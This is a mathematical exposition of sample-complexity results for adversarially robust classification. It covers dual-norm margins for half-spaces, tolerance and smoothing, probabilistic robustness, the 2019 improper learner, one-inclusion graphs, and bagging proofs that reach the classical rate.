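A linear classifier predicts +1 if w·x > b and −1 if w·x < b, where w is a list of D weights. Suppose the adversary may add any δ whose norm ‖δ‖ is at most r. The score then changes from w·x − b to w·x − b + w·δ, so only the term w·δ matters. Its largest value over all δ of norm at most 1 is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*. The adversary can therefore push the score towards the wrong label by r‖w‖* and no further. If we count a score of zero as an error, the classifier is right on the whole ball exactly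 when

y(w·x − b) > r‖w‖*.

For a linear classifier with weight vector w, the infinitely many conditions, one for each perturbation, reduce to a single inequality whose threshold is shifted by r times the dual norm of w. If the adversary may change every feature by up to r, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If the adversary may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to r, it is the Euclidean length of w. With w = (3, −4) and r = 0.1, the threshold shifts by 0.7 in the first case and by 0.5 in the second.

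Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, used this inequality to prove that the robust loss class of half-spaces has VC dimension D + 1, the same as without an adversary. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not change the classifier, so we can scale them until ‖w‖* = 1. A classifier is then robustly right on example i when its value y_i(w·x_i − b) exceeds r.
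2. These values depend linearly on the D + 1 numbers in w and b. For n examples, the possible lists of n values therefore lie in a subspace of dimension at most D + 1.
3. If n is at least D + 2, some nonzero list u is orthogonal to this subspace. We can choose its sign so that its entries add up to zero or more.
4. Suppose a classifier were robustly right exactly where u_i is positive. Then the sum of u_i·(value_i − r) would be positive. But orthogonality makes this sum equal to −r·Σu_i, which is at most zero.

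No classifier can produce the error pattern in step 4, so the robust loss class cannot shatter D + 2 examples. It can shatter D + 1, because we can move the points of an ordinary shattered set far enough apart that a shift of r does not matter. RERM therefore learns half-spaces robustly with the classical number of examples, which is of order (D + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting.

A stronger adversary can lower the VC dimension. If it can add the same constant, of any size, to every pixel value, it can fool every linear classifier whose weights do not add up to zero. The remaining classifiers have one fewer free weight, so the VC dimension drops to D.

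The proof requires a convex, symmetric perturbation region of the same shape around every input. Without this condition, the robust loss class can have arbitrarily large VC dimension even for half-spaces in the plane, which have VC dimension 3. For any s, let 2^s points on a circle represent the strings of s bits, and let U(x_i) contain the points whose string has a 1 in position i. A straight line can separate any one of these points from all the others, so for every string there is a half-space with robust errors on exactly the examples x_i where the string has a 1. The robust loss class therefore shatters the s examples.

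The VC dimension v of the robust loss class can be large even when the perturbation set is a norm ball and H is simple. Cullina and colleagues consider points with D integer coordinates and an adversary that may change each coordinate by at most 1. For every point p, H contains the classifier that predicts +1 at p and −1 everywhere else, so d = 1. Take D inputs with label −1, where the i-th input has −1 in position i and 1 in all other positions. If every coordinate of p is 0 or 1, the classifier for p has a robust error on the i-th input exactly when p_i = 0, because otherwise p and the input differ by 2 in position i. All 2^D error patterns occur, so v is at least D.

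Each input in this example has 3^D perturbations, and the enlarged-sample count limits v to about 3.2D + 3.1. The logarithmic bound is thus fairly accurate even for an ordinary perturbation set with no private points. If we allow real coordinates, k becomes infinite but v stays finite. A classifier errs on a negative input when p lies in the box around that input, or equivalently when the input lies in the box around p. Axis-aligned boxes have VC dimension 2D, so v lies between D and 2D.

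### Margins and the number of features

Without an adversary, bounds based on margins can avoid the number of features altogether. If inputs have Euclidean length at most u and the weights have length at most W, the Rademacher complexity of the scores is at most uW/√m. The adversary subtracts r‖w‖* from every score, which adds at most

r·max‖w‖*/√m

to the complexity, because the sum of m random signs has an average absolute value of at most √m. Dong Yin, Kannan Ramchandran and Peter Bartlett studied this additional term in 2019, as did Pranjal Awasthi, Natalie Frank and Mehryar Mohri in 2020.

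The choice of norms for the perturbation and the weights determines whether the extra term depends on the number of features D. If the adversary may change every feature by up to r and the weights have Euclidean length at most W, the sum of the absolute weights can be as large as W√D, so the extra term is rW√(D/m). If we instead limit the sum of the absolute weights to W, the term is rW/√m, which does not depend on D.

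How much the adversary increases the bound depends on the length of the inputs. With 3,072 features and r = 8/255, r√D is about 1.74, so for inputs of length 1 the extra term is larger than the ordinary bound. But an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 can have a length of up to 55, and the extra term adds only about 3% to a bound that uses that length.

*Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2024) states the bound uW/√m too generally, for any norm on the inputs and the dual norm on the weights. If u limits the largest feature and W limits the sum of the absolute weights, the complexity depends on the largest of D random sums, which can be about √(2·ln D) times as large as a typical one. For 3,072 features, this factor is about 4.

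### Grids and the points between them

Replacing a ball with a finite grid and applying the bounds for finite perturbation sets does not work for a general VC class. For example, consider the classifiers on the real line that each predict +1 at a single point and −1 everywhere else. If that point lies in the ball around a negative input but between grid points, the classifier is correct at every grid point in the ball and still makes a robust error. A finer grid doesn't help, because the class contains another classifier whose error lies between the new grid points.

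To control the gaps, we need classifiers that cannot change their minds too quickly. Suppose h(x) is the sign of a score g(x), and moving the input by a distance t changes the score by at most Lt. This is a Lipschitz bound with constant L. Suppose also that every point of the ball is within η of some grid point, and that the score has the correct sign with a margin above Lη at every grid point. For any z in the ball and its nearest grid point c,

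y·g(z) ≥ y·g(c) − Lη > 0,

so the classifier is right on the entire ball. With L = 10 and η = 0.05, it needs a margin of 0.5.

Neither a limit on the score's slope nor a large margin at the grid points is enough alone. A slowly changing score that is barely positive at two neighbouring grid points can fall below zero between them. A large margin doesn't prevent this if the slope is unlimited, because the score can then drop sharply between grid points.

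With a large enough margin, we can dispense with the grid. Bertolace and colleagues use only the score at the original input, which is the same as a grid with one point and η = r. Their robust error bound charges each training example a penalty of

max(0, 2 − y·g(x)/(Lr)),

and adds 2/(Lr) times the Rademacher complexity of the scores, plus a small term for δ. An example costs nothing only if its margin is at least 2Lr. The bound is about as large as one for ordinary learning with the same penalty, but it compares the learner with classifiers that have such margins. A classifier that is robustly right with a thin margin gets no credit.

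A grid lowers the required margin from order Lr to order Lη, at the cost of a longer list. Suppose we want a net in which every point of the ball has a neighbour within γr. We can choose points in the ball that are more than γr apart until no further point fits. Balls of radius γr/2 around the chosen points don't overlap, and they all lie in a ball of radius r + γr/2. Comparing volumes gives

k ≤ (1 + 2/γ)^D.

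The smaller balls around the points have to cover the original ball, so at least (1/γ)^D points are necessary. The logarithm of the list length is therefore proportional to D, and log k in the sample bounds becomes D·log(1 + 2/γ).

In two dimensions with γ = 0.1, the net has at most 441 points. The k-fold lemma then limits v to about 9,100·d and the enlarged-sample count to about 21·d. Here d must be the pseudo-dimension of the scores, which counts patterns of scores above and below chosen levels, because training now requires a margin as well as the right label. For linear scores, d is still D + 1.

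### Eight-bit images

For digital images the grid is exact. A file stores every colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so no image lies between grid points, and we need no Lipschitz bound. This assumes that the adversary can submit only stored images.

In the earlier example of 32 by 32 colour images, with 3,072 values and changes of up to 8 levels, k is at most 17^3072 and log₂(k) is about 12,557. The k-fold lemma limits v to about 2·10^3784 times d, which is too large to be useful. The enlarged-sample count gives about 25,000·d. For RERM in the realizable setting with d = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, about 2.5 million images are then sufficient, compared with about 2,200 without an adversary. The bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri has no k, so it is the same for both problems, although their learner outputs a vote.

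The logarithmic bound also depends on image resolution. At 224 by 224 pixels, the same photographs have 49 times as many values as at 32 by 32, so log k is 49 times as large. Doubling the adversary's limit from 8 to 16 levels raises log k by only 23%.

Some of this growth is unavoidable for uniform convergence. The classifiers that each predict +1 at a single image have d = 1, but their robust loss class has a VC dimension of at least 3,072. We can show this by adapting the example of Cullina and colleagues so that the single image has only the levels 100 and 101. The i-th negative input has level 92 in position i and level 100 elsewhere, so a change of up to 8 levels can reach 100 in position i but not 101.

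For linear classifiers, however, counting perturbations gives a bound on v that is much too large. With d = 3,073, the enlarged-sample bound is about 77 million, while the half-space theorem limits v to 3,073 if we ignore the clipping of very dark and very bright values. The worst perturbation of a linear classifier changes every value by the full 8 levels, up or down depending only on the sign of its weight, so almost all of the 17^3072 versions are irrelevant.

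### Tolerance

In practice, nobody knows the exact radius within which an image keeps its label. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, argue that it makes little sense to compete exactly with the best classifier at a radius chosen somewhat arbitrarily. Write R_r(h) for the robust error when U(x) is the ball of radius r around x. A tolerant learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a classifier ĥ with

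R_r(ĥ) ≤ inf over h in H of R_{(1+γ)r}(h) + ε.

The adversary still has radius r, but the learner's robust error is compared with the best robust error in H at radius (1 + γ)r. The realizable setting now requires some hypothesis in H to have zero robust error at the larger radius.

Tolerance can make the guarantee much weaker. Suppose half of the inputs are negative examples at −1.05 and half are positive examples at 1.05. For r = 1, the threshold at 0 has robust error zero. With γ = 0.1, the perturbation intervals grow to radius 1.1 and overlap, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 50% on them, and the guarantee allows a robust error of 50% plus ε. Tolerance weakens the guarantee only slightly only if few inputs lie this close to the other class.

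What the learner gains is room for smoothing, the step that takes the majority label in a small ball around each point. If this ball has radius γr and its centre z is within r of x, it lies entirely inside the larger ball around x. It fills a share of

(1 + 1/γ)^(−D)

of the larger ball's volume. A smoothed classifier can thus err at z only if the original one errs on at least half of this share.

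The first algorithm of Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner is a version of the common "perturb-and-smooth" approach. It randomly perturbs each training input, trains an ordinary learner such as ERM on the results, and smooths the output. In the realizable setting it needs

d·(1 + 1/γ)^(O(D))/ε

examples, where O(D) stands for a constant multiple of D. The reason for the exponential factor is easiest to see if the perturbations are uniform on the larger ball. A robust error of the smoothed classifier then implies that the unsmoothed one is wrong on at least a share (1 + 1/γ)^(−D)/2 of that ball. To keep the robust error below ε, the learner has to bring its ordinary error on perturbed inputs below ε times this share. With γ = 0.1 and D = 3, that means below ε/2,662, and with D = 20 the method is already hopeless. Without tolerance, they show, perturb-and-smooth can fail outright.

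Their second algorithm uses sample compression and reduces the requirement to order

d·D·log(1 + 1/γ)/ε²

in the agnostic setting, up to further logarithms. It avoids the dual VC dimension, which appeared in earlier compression bounds, but is much more complicated. Ashtiani and colleagues state both results for general metric spaces, with the doubling dimension in place of D. This is the logarithm to base 2 of how many balls of half the radius one may need to cover a ball.

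In *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022), Robi Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied the tolerant setting because learning can fail for complex perturbation regions even with very simple classes. They enlarge each region by a fixed distance rather than a percentage, so the region need not be a ball. A modified RERM is then enough, with a sample size polynomial in d and the dimension, but only if the class meets an additional regularity condition.

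In 2025, Ashtiani and colleagues removed that condition with the method already described, RERM followed by smoothing. The proof uses a finite set of points in each ball, but not a grid in the previous sense:

1. For each input x, choose a finite set C(x) in the larger ball that contains a point from every error region filling at least a share η of the ball. Since H has finite VC dimension, about d/η points suffice, up to a logarithm. The learner never has to construct this set.
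2. In the realizable setting, RERM makes no errors anywhere in the larger balls around the training inputs, so it makes none on the sets C(x).
3. The bound for finite lists carries this over to new inputs. With on the order of d·log(d/η)/ε examples, RERM's output is right on all of C(x) for all but a fraction ε of inputs, ignoring further logarithms.
4. On those inputs, its errors fill less than a share η of the larger ball. If η is half of (1 + 1/γ)^(−D), they cannot form a majority in any of the smoothing balls, so the smoothed classifier is right at every perturbation within r.

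Here smoothing does the work of the Lipschitz bound. The list has about 2d·(1 + 1/γ)^D points, but only its logarithm enters the sample size. Montasser gives the resulting rate as

(d·(log d + D·log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ))/ε,

up to logarithms, and calls it the best previous bound. His bagging method removes the terms with D and γ.

For 8-bit images, this bound is hardly better than listing every perturbation. If the learner competes at radius 9 instead of 8, γ is 1/8 and D·log₂(1 + 1/γ) is about 9,700, compared with 12,557 for log₂(k). But tolerance also covers real-valued inputs, for which k is infinite.

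Smoothing also adds computation to each prediction, because it needs the classifier's labels at many nearby points. Allowing a larger tolerance γ does not make proper learning possible instead. For any upper limit on γ, the 2025 impossibility theorem gives a single class that no proper learner can learn at any positive γ up to that limit.

In metric spaces without a finite doubling dimension, a cover of the whole input space can take the place of local nets. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) constructs a compression scheme whose size is

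d·log(e·N/d),

where N is the number of balls in a cover of the space at the scale of the tolerance. The price is that N depends on the entire space and not on one perturbation set. For the same images and a tolerance of one level, covering all 256 levels of a colour value takes 86 intervals of three levels, so log₂(N) is about 19,700.

### Ignoring a small share of the perturbations

Learning with tolerance still requires protection against every perturbation within r. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) drops this requirement and introduces a milder criterion, which ignores errors on up to a share ρ of the perturbations. Raman and colleagues later examined this criterion.

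Robey and colleagues prove that for every ρ₀ below 1/2 there is a hypothesis class for which the sample size is of order

- log(1/ρ₀)/ε² if ρ = 0,
- 1/ε² if ρ is between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₀.

The proof adapts the private-perturbation construction. It uses about 1 + log₂(1/ρ₀) inputs and replaces each private point with a region so small that any one classifier's errors together occupy at most a fraction ρ₀ of any perturbation set. When ρ = 0, the loss class shatters all these inputs. Once ρ reaches ρ₀, errors in the private regions no longer affect the loss.

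For ρ₀ = 1%, the construction has eight inputs, so the sample size falls by roughly a factor of eight. This happens because all classifiers in the class have the same loss on every example at level ρ₀, so the 1/ε² examples serve only to estimate their common error. The published proof assigns this loss class a VC dimension of 1, but its case analysis implies 0. The result shows only that ignoring rare perturbations can help for some classes. Raman and colleagues showed that proper learning fails at a fixed positive ρ for other classes of VC dimension 1.

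Raman and colleagues obtained a guarantee for every VC class by changing the comparison. Their learner may ignore a share ρ of perturbations, but competes with the lowest fully robust error in H. RERM then succeeds, and a larger sample permits a smaller ρ. The finite sets from the tolerance proof give a short way to see this. About d/ρ points in each U(x), again up to a logarithm, are enough to detect every error region that fills at least a share ρ. The bound for finite lists then requires on the order of

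(d·log(d/ρ) + log(1/δ))/ε²

examples in the agnostic setting. This has no D, because we do not have to convert a share of the volume into a radius. For d = 10 and ρ = 1%, log₂(d/ρ) is about 10, compared with 12,557 for the full list of image perturbations.

An adversary, however, does not draw perturbations at random. Robey and colleagues trained networks to keep the average loss low on the worst share ρ of randomly sampled perturbations, and tested them on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. Perturbations could change each colour value by up to 8 levels. The table gives the percentage of images the networks classified correctly, including under a gradient-based attack that searches for a perturbation that causes an error.

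| Training | Unaltered | At least 99% of perturbations right | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Probabilistic | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

Probabilistic training almost preserves ordinary accuracy and does best on random perturbations, but the attack fools it on nearly every image. Smaller values of ρ improve accuracy under attack but reduce it on unaltered images. The third column is a rough estimate because it uses 100 random perturbations per image. An image on which 2% of perturbations fool the network would pass this test about 40% of the time.

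Linear classifiers show why random perturbations are so much weaker. For a Euclidean ball in many dimensions, Robey and colleagues calculate that ignoring a share ρ reduces the shift in the threshold from r‖w‖ to about

r‖w‖·q/√D,

where q is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ρ. For ρ = 1%, q is 2.33, and with 3,072 features the shift is only 4% of the worst case. They present this as good news, because the loss of ordinary accuracy vanishes as D grows. But it vanishes because the classifier has to withstand less and less.

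Guaranteeing protection against even half of the worst-case shift would require ρ to be below (3/4)^(D/2), which is less than 10^(−191) for these images. A random sample would practically never include such a perturbation. The sample bound with log(d/ρ) still applies, but log₂(1/ρ) is then at least 637 for these images and grows in proportion to D.

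## How an infinite perturbation set was reduced to a finite one

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) was the first paper to prove that a learner needs neither margins nor tolerance if it may output a majority vote. The proof replaces the infinitely many perturbations of the training inputs with finitely many representatives, then treats these as a list.

### The construction

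In the realizable setting, the learner works as follows:

1. Choose a number n of order d and run RERM on every subset of n training examples. This gives a list of at most about m^O(d) classifiers.
2. Call two perturbed points equivalent if every classifier on the list gives them the same label. Equivalent points form a cell.
3. Keep one point from each cell.
4. Run a boosting algorithm on these points until at least 5/9 of the classifiers in its vote are right at each of them.
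5. Thin the vote to about d* members, where d* is the dual VC dimension.

For example, take thresholds on a line and an adversary that can shift an input by any real number up to 2 in either direction. The sample has negative inputs at 0 and 3 and positive inputs at 9 and 12, and n = 2, so RERM is run on pairs of examples. Suppose RERM puts its threshold in the middle of the range that leaves no robust errors, or far to one side if both examples have the same label. The pairs with different labels then give thresholds at 4.5, 6 (twice) and 7.5.

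The perturbed points fill the intervals from −2 to 5 and from 7 to 14. The threshold at 4.5 cuts the first interval in two, the one at 7.5 cuts the second in two, and the one at 6 lies in the gap between them, so there are four cells. The points 0, 4.8, 7.2 and 10 represent these cells. The threshold at 4.5 is wrong at 4.8 and the one at 7.5 is wrong at 7.2, but the majority vote of the three is right at all four points. None of the thresholds changes its label inside a cell, so the vote is right throughout both intervals.

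Boosting builds the vote by shifting weight towards the points that earlier classifiers got wrong. Every round requires a classifier with a weighted error below 1/3, and the list always contains one. Suppose we draw n representatives at random according to the current weights. If n is a large enough multiple of d, the ordinary PAC guarantee implies that, with positive probability, every member of H that classifies the drawn points correctly has a weighted error below 1/3, so at least one such set of n points exists. Each of its points is a perturbation of some training example. Training RERM on those examples gives a classifier that is right on all their perturbations, including the drawn points, so its weighted error is below 1/3. This classifier is on the list because step 1 tried every subset.

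The same argument shows that points with opposite labels never share a cell. If we put half the weight on each of two such points, some classifier on the list has an error below 1/3. Its error can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, so it must be 0, and the classifier separates the two points.

### Counting the cells with the dual VC dimension

The predicted labels form a table with a row for each classifier and a column for each point. The VC dimension limits the number of different rows. Each cell of points corresponds to one distinct column, so limiting the number of cells requires the same measure with rows and columns exchanged. This is the dual VC dimension d*, the largest number s for which H contains s classifiers that produce all 2^s combinations of labels, each at some point.

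Two overlapping intervals produce all four combinations, since a point can lie in both, in either one alone, or in neither. Three intervals have six endpoints, which cut the line into at most seven pieces. The two outermost pieces lie outside all three intervals, so the intervals produce at most six of the eight combinations needed. Intervals therefore have d* = 2, the same as d. Thresholds have d* = 1, because two of them cut the line into only three pieces.

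For other classes, d* is much larger than d. Take eight points named 000 to 111 and three classifiers, where the i-th classifier predicts +1 if the i-th bit of the point's name is 1. All eight combinations occur, so d* = 3. But d is only 1, because shattering two points takes four classifiers. With 2^(d+1) − 1 classifiers and a point for every string of that length, the same construction gives

d* = 2^(d+1) − 1.

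No class of VC dimension d can exceed this value. Suppose that 2^(d+1) classifiers in H produced every combination of predictions. We could name each one with a different string of d + 1 bits. For each position j, there would be a point at which every classifier predicts according to the j-th bit of its name. H would then label these d + 1 points in all possible ways, contradicting the assumption that it has VC dimension d.

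For d = 10, d* can be as large as 2,047, but it is much smaller for many familiar classes. Montasser notes that d* = d for half-spaces, and that d* is at most polynomial in d for feed-forward networks with threshold activations.

The Sauer–Shelah lemma also holds with points and classifiers exchanged. A list of M classifiers therefore creates at most (eM/d*)^(d*) cells, provided M is at least d*. Since M is about m^O(d), the number of cells is at most about

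m^O(d·d*).

For thresholds and 1,000 examples, there are 499,500 pairs and so at most 499,501 cells, even though each input has infinitely many perturbations.

### Where log k reappears

The number of cells now takes the place of k in determining how many rounds boosting needs. All representatives start with equal weight. In each round, the algorithm shrinks the weight of the points that the new classifier labels correctly. These points hold at least 2/3 of the total weight, so the total falls exponentially. If fewer than 5/9 of the classifiers labeled a point correctly, its weight would fall more slowly and, after enough rounds, exceed the total, which is impossible. Each point's initial share is one divided by the number of points, so the number of rounds only has to grow with the logarithm of that number. The boosting lemma required 1,032 rounds for 10,000 points, and it requires about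 1,470 for half a million cells.

In general, boosting takes on the order of d·d*·log(m/d) rounds, compared with log(mk) for a finite list. Each round adds one classifier that depends on n training examples, so the whole vote depends on about

d²·d*·log(m/d)

examples.

The sample compression argument turns this number into an error bound. Suppose q of the m examples determine the classifier and it has no robust training errors. For a fixed choice of these q examples, the other m − q are a fresh test. A classifier with robust error above ε passes it with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−q). There are at most m^q ways to choose the q examples in order, so a union bound shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robust error is at most

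(q·ln(m) + ln(1/δ))/(m − q).

Reducing the vote to about d* members, as in the two-layer method of 2020, lowers q to order d·d*, and the vote still classifies every representative correctly.

The final sample bound no longer depends on the number of rounds or the number of cells, so the number of cells only has to be finite. Even the trivial count of 2^M cells for M classifiers would give the same bound. The dual VC dimension remains in the bound because of the thinning step, not the grid.

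### The bounds and what they cost

In the realizable setting, the theorem requires on the order of

(d·d*/ε)·log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε

examples. For d = 10, the product d·d* is 100 if d* equals d, and 20,470 in the worst case. If q were exactly this product, the compression bound with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 would require about 9,300 examples for d* = 10 and 3.1 million for d* = 2,047. The true constants are much larger, since keeping the thinned vote within 1/18 of the original already costs a factor of order 18² = 324.

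A class can have a large d* and still be easy to learn. The class constructed above with d* = 2,047 has 2,047 members, so a union bound applies directly. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, RERM needs only 123 examples, whatever the perturbation sets are.

For the agnostic setting, RERM first finds the largest part of the sample on which some member of H has no robust errors. On this part, the problem is realizable. The learner then boosts again, this time treating each example with all its perturbations as one unit, and uses the realizable method to supply classifiers with robust error of at most 1/3. After 1 + 48·ln(m) rounds, or 443 for 10,000 examples, the vote is right on every perturbation of every example in this part. Its robust training error is therefore no higher than that of the best member of H. A version of the compression bound gives a sample size of order

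(d·d*·log(d·d*)/ε²)·log²(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε².

Both bounds can be exponential in d, while the classical lower bounds are linear. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* asked whether a new analysis or a different improper learner could close this gap. Better compression schemes might also have helped, but it was a well-known open problem whether every VC class has a scheme of size proportional to d.

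The learner is too slow for any practical use. It calls RERM on the order of m^d times and needs on the order of m^(d·d*) time and memory for the weights. With 10,000 training examples, there are about 3·10^33 subsets of size 10, and for d = 10 the proof requires subsets larger than 10.

### A grid cut by classifiers and one cut by geometry

A geometric grid needed a Lipschitz bound because a classifier can err in the gaps between grid points. The 2019 construction has no such gaps for the classifiers on its list, because they define the cells and each makes the same prediction at equivalent points. For example, no geometric grid works for the classifiers that each predict +1 at a single point. In the 2019 construction, each such point forms its own cell if its classifier is on the list and the point lies in a perturbation set. No two of these classifiers predict +1 at the same point, so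 d* = 1 and there is at most one more cell than there are classifiers on the list.

The number of features D also no longer appears in the count. The logarithm of the size of a geometric net grows like D·log(1 + 2/γ), while the logarithm of the number of cells grows like d·d*·log(m/d), and defining the cells doesn't require a distance between perturbations.

Checking the representatives is enough only for votes among classifiers on the list. Another classifier in H may be correct at every representative and still err elsewhere in a cell. So we cannot use the number of cells as k in the log k bound for RERM, which has to hold for all of H. Unlike a geometric net, the cells also depend on the training sample.

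### The optimal learner of 2022

*Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) takes a different approach and constructs a learner that is optimal up to constant factors for every H and U in the realizable setting. The learner is based on the one-inclusion graph, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced for ordinary learning in 1994.

The vertices of the original graph are the labellings that H produces on n given points, and an edge joins two labellings that differ at one point. For thresholds on three points, the four labellings form a path: −−−, −−+, −++, +++. The learner gives each edge a direction and uses it to predict. If it knows the labels of all points but one, and both labels are possible for the remaining point, the two candidate labellings share an edge, and the learner chooses the one the edge points to. When we leave out each point in turn,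 the number of errors is the number of edges that point away from the true labelling. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth showed that the edges can always be directed so that at most d leave any vertex, which makes the expected error at most d/n.

With an adversary, the learner receives a perturbation z instead of the input x. The learner would build a different graph for each z in U(x), and a wrong prediction on any z counts as a robust error. Montasser and colleagues therefore use one graph for all possible inputs. In this global one-inclusion graph, each vertex is a dataset of n labelled examples on which some member of H has no robust errors. An edge joins two datasets if they share n − 1 examples and their remaining examples have opposite labels and a common perturbation z. Each common perturbation gives a separate edge.

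For thresholds with shifts of up to 2, suppose one dataset has a negative example at 0 and a positive one at 9, and another has negative examples at 0 and 6. The inputs 9 and 6 can both be shifted to any point from 7 to 8. A learner that has seen only the example at 0 and receives z = 7.5 cannot tell whether z came from the positive input 9 or the negative input 6. The direction of the edge for 7.5 determines which label the learner predicts.

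The adversarial out-degree of a dataset is the number of its examples with at least one outgoing edge. An example with several outgoing edges counts only once, because one successful perturbation causes a robust error. If no dataset has an adversarial out-degree above a, the corresponding learner has an expected robust error of at most a/n after training on n − 1 examples. The optimal learner directs the edges to minimize the largest adversarial out-degree.

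To prove optimality, the paper uses any competing learner to choose a direction for each edge. Suppose an edge for z joins two datasets of size 2n, and the competitor trains on n random draws from one of them. Given that the differing example is not drawn, the training data have the same distribution for both datasets, but the correct labels of z are opposite. The competitor must therefore err with probability at least 1/2 on at least one of the two differing examples, and the paper directs the edge away from that example's dataset. A large adversarial out-degree then implies a large error for the competitor. The optimal learner's worst expected robust error after 2n − 1 examples is therefore at most four times any competitor's after n. For example, if some learner guarantees an error of at most 2.5% with 1,000 examples, the optimal learner guarantees at most 10% with 1,999.

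Unlike the 2019 learner, this learner uses the perturbation sets of inputs outside the sample. Montasser and colleagues show that this can be necessary. In their example, the inputs come in pairs, one always positive and one always negative, with a third point between them that H can label freely. The third point is a perturbation of one of the two inputs, but if neither is in the training sample, a learner given only the perturbation sets of its training inputs cannot determine which. With 3m pairs and m training examples, at least 2m pairs have neither input in the sample. The learner can do no better than chance on each of these, so it makes at least m errors on average over 6m equally likely inputs, a robust error of at least 1/6. A learner given all of U needs no data. However, H has infinite VC dimension here, so the example does not show that the 2019 learner is poor for VC classes.

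### A dimension and a conjecture

The graph also leads to a dimension that characterises robust learnability. Let ω be the largest n for which some finite part of the graph on datasets of size n has the following property: however we direct its edges, some dataset has an adversarial out-degree of at least n/3. Robust learning is possible exactly when ω is finite. In the realizable setting, the required sample size is at least of order ω/ε and at most of order

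(ω/ε)·log²(ω/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε.

The VC dimension cannot serve this purpose because it does not depend on U. In the earlier example of an adversary that can turn any input into any other, d is infinite if there are infinitely many inputs. But every dataset that H can label robustly has only one label. For n above 1, any shared example determines this label, so the graph has no edges and ω is at most 1.

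An optimal learner did not by itself improve the bound in terms of d, because the proof compares it with other learners, and the best known general guarantee was still the one from 2019. Up to logarithms, Montasser and colleagues could therefore bound ω only by order d·d*, or by the VC dimension v of the robust loss class where that is smaller. For linear classifiers and norm balls, v is of order d, so the bound on ω is too, up to logarithms. For a general class with d = 10, the bound could still be of order 20,470.

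They conjectured that ω is at most of order d for every class and every perturbation map. They believed that one could direct the edges of the global graph so that every adversarial out-degree is at most a constant times d, much as in the original graph. The sample size would then match the classical rate up to logarithms, without depending on k or d*. Montasser proved the conjecture in 2026 by analysing a much simpler learner.

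## Bagging: a sample bound without the number of perturbations

The simpler learner uses bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging runs one training procedure on many random parts of the sample and combines the resulting classifiers by vote. In August 2026, Montasser proved that bagging RERMs attains the classical rate in the realizable setting for every perturbation map, including those with infinite perturbation sets. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri independently proved the same result by a different argument and also attained the classical rate in the agnostic setting.

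| Setting | Order of the sample size | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | Montasser; Hanneke and Shaeiri |
| Agnostic | (d·log²(m) + log(1/δ))/ε² | Montasser |
| Agnostic | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² | Hanneke and Shaeiri |

No learner can improve the first and last rates by more than a constant factor for every perturbation map, because ordinary learning is the special case in which U(x) contains only x.

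Both papers are preprints, and both disclose that AI models helped develop the ideas behind the proofs, which is a reason to check the arguments with some care. Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof for the realizable case is short enough to check by hand.

### Why a vote succeeds where one RERM fails

We return to the class of 16 classifiers on four positive inputs, each with eight perturbations. Suppose the sample contains all four inputs and we leave out x_1 as a test. RERM can then train on any of the eight subsets of the other three inputs. Suppose it breaks ties as badly as possible, returning the classifier with a robust error on every input outside the training subset. It then returns h_1001 when trained on x_2 and x_3, and h_1111 when trained on the empty subset.

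Each of the eight classifiers errs on a different perturbation of x_1, so each has robust loss 1 there. Seven of the eight are right on any given perturbation, so their majority vote is right on the whole perturbation set.

The difference lies in the order of the worst case and the average. If A is the random subset on which RERM trains and h_A the classifier it returns, then in this example

- the average over A of max over z in U(x_1) of 1[h_A(z) ≠ y] is 1,
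- the max over z in U(x_1) of the average over A of 1[h_A(z) ≠ y] is 1/8.

The adversary chooses a separate perturbation for each classifier in the first expression, but must choose one perturbation against all of them in the second. A majority vote errs at z only if at least half of its members err there, so the second expression is the one that matters for the vote. Montasser shows that, for RERMs trained on m random examples, the average of the second expression over new test examples is at most of order d/m, up to a logarithmic factor. For classes without a proper learner, the first expression can stay above a positive constant however large m is.

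### At most 60d mistakes

The proof by Hanneke and Shaeiri uses every subset of the sample. Suppose some member of H makes no robust errors on a sample of m examples. For each of the 2^m subsets A, let h_A be the classifier that RERM returns when it trains on A. For each example i, the 2^(m−1) classifiers whose subsets omit i vote, and i counts as a mistake if the vote errs anywhere in U(x_i). Let q be the total number of mistakes. The claim is that q is at most 60d.

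1. For each mistake, choose one perturbation z_i in U(x_i) at which the vote is wrong. Call it the witness, and keep the q witnesses fixed from here on.
2. Count the errors witness by witness. At z_i, at least half of the classifiers that omit i are wrong, which makes at least 2^(m−2) of them. The total over all witnesses is at least (q/4)·2^m, so the 2^m classifiers err on average at a quarter of the witnesses or more.
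3. At least 1/16 of the classifiers must then err at q/5 witnesses or more. If fewer did, the average would be below q/16 + (15/16)·(q/5), which is exactly q/4.
4. Count the same errors pattern by pattern. If q is at least d, the Sauer–Shelah lemma allows H at most (eq/d)^d labellings of the q witnesses. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors therefore comes from at least 2^m/(16·(eq/d)^d) different subsets.
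5. If h_A errs at z_i, then A omits example i, because RERM is right on every perturbation of the examples it trains on. All the subsets behind the pattern in step 4 thus omit the same q/5 or more examples. At most 2^(m−q/5) subsets do that.

Comparing the two numbers of subsets gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

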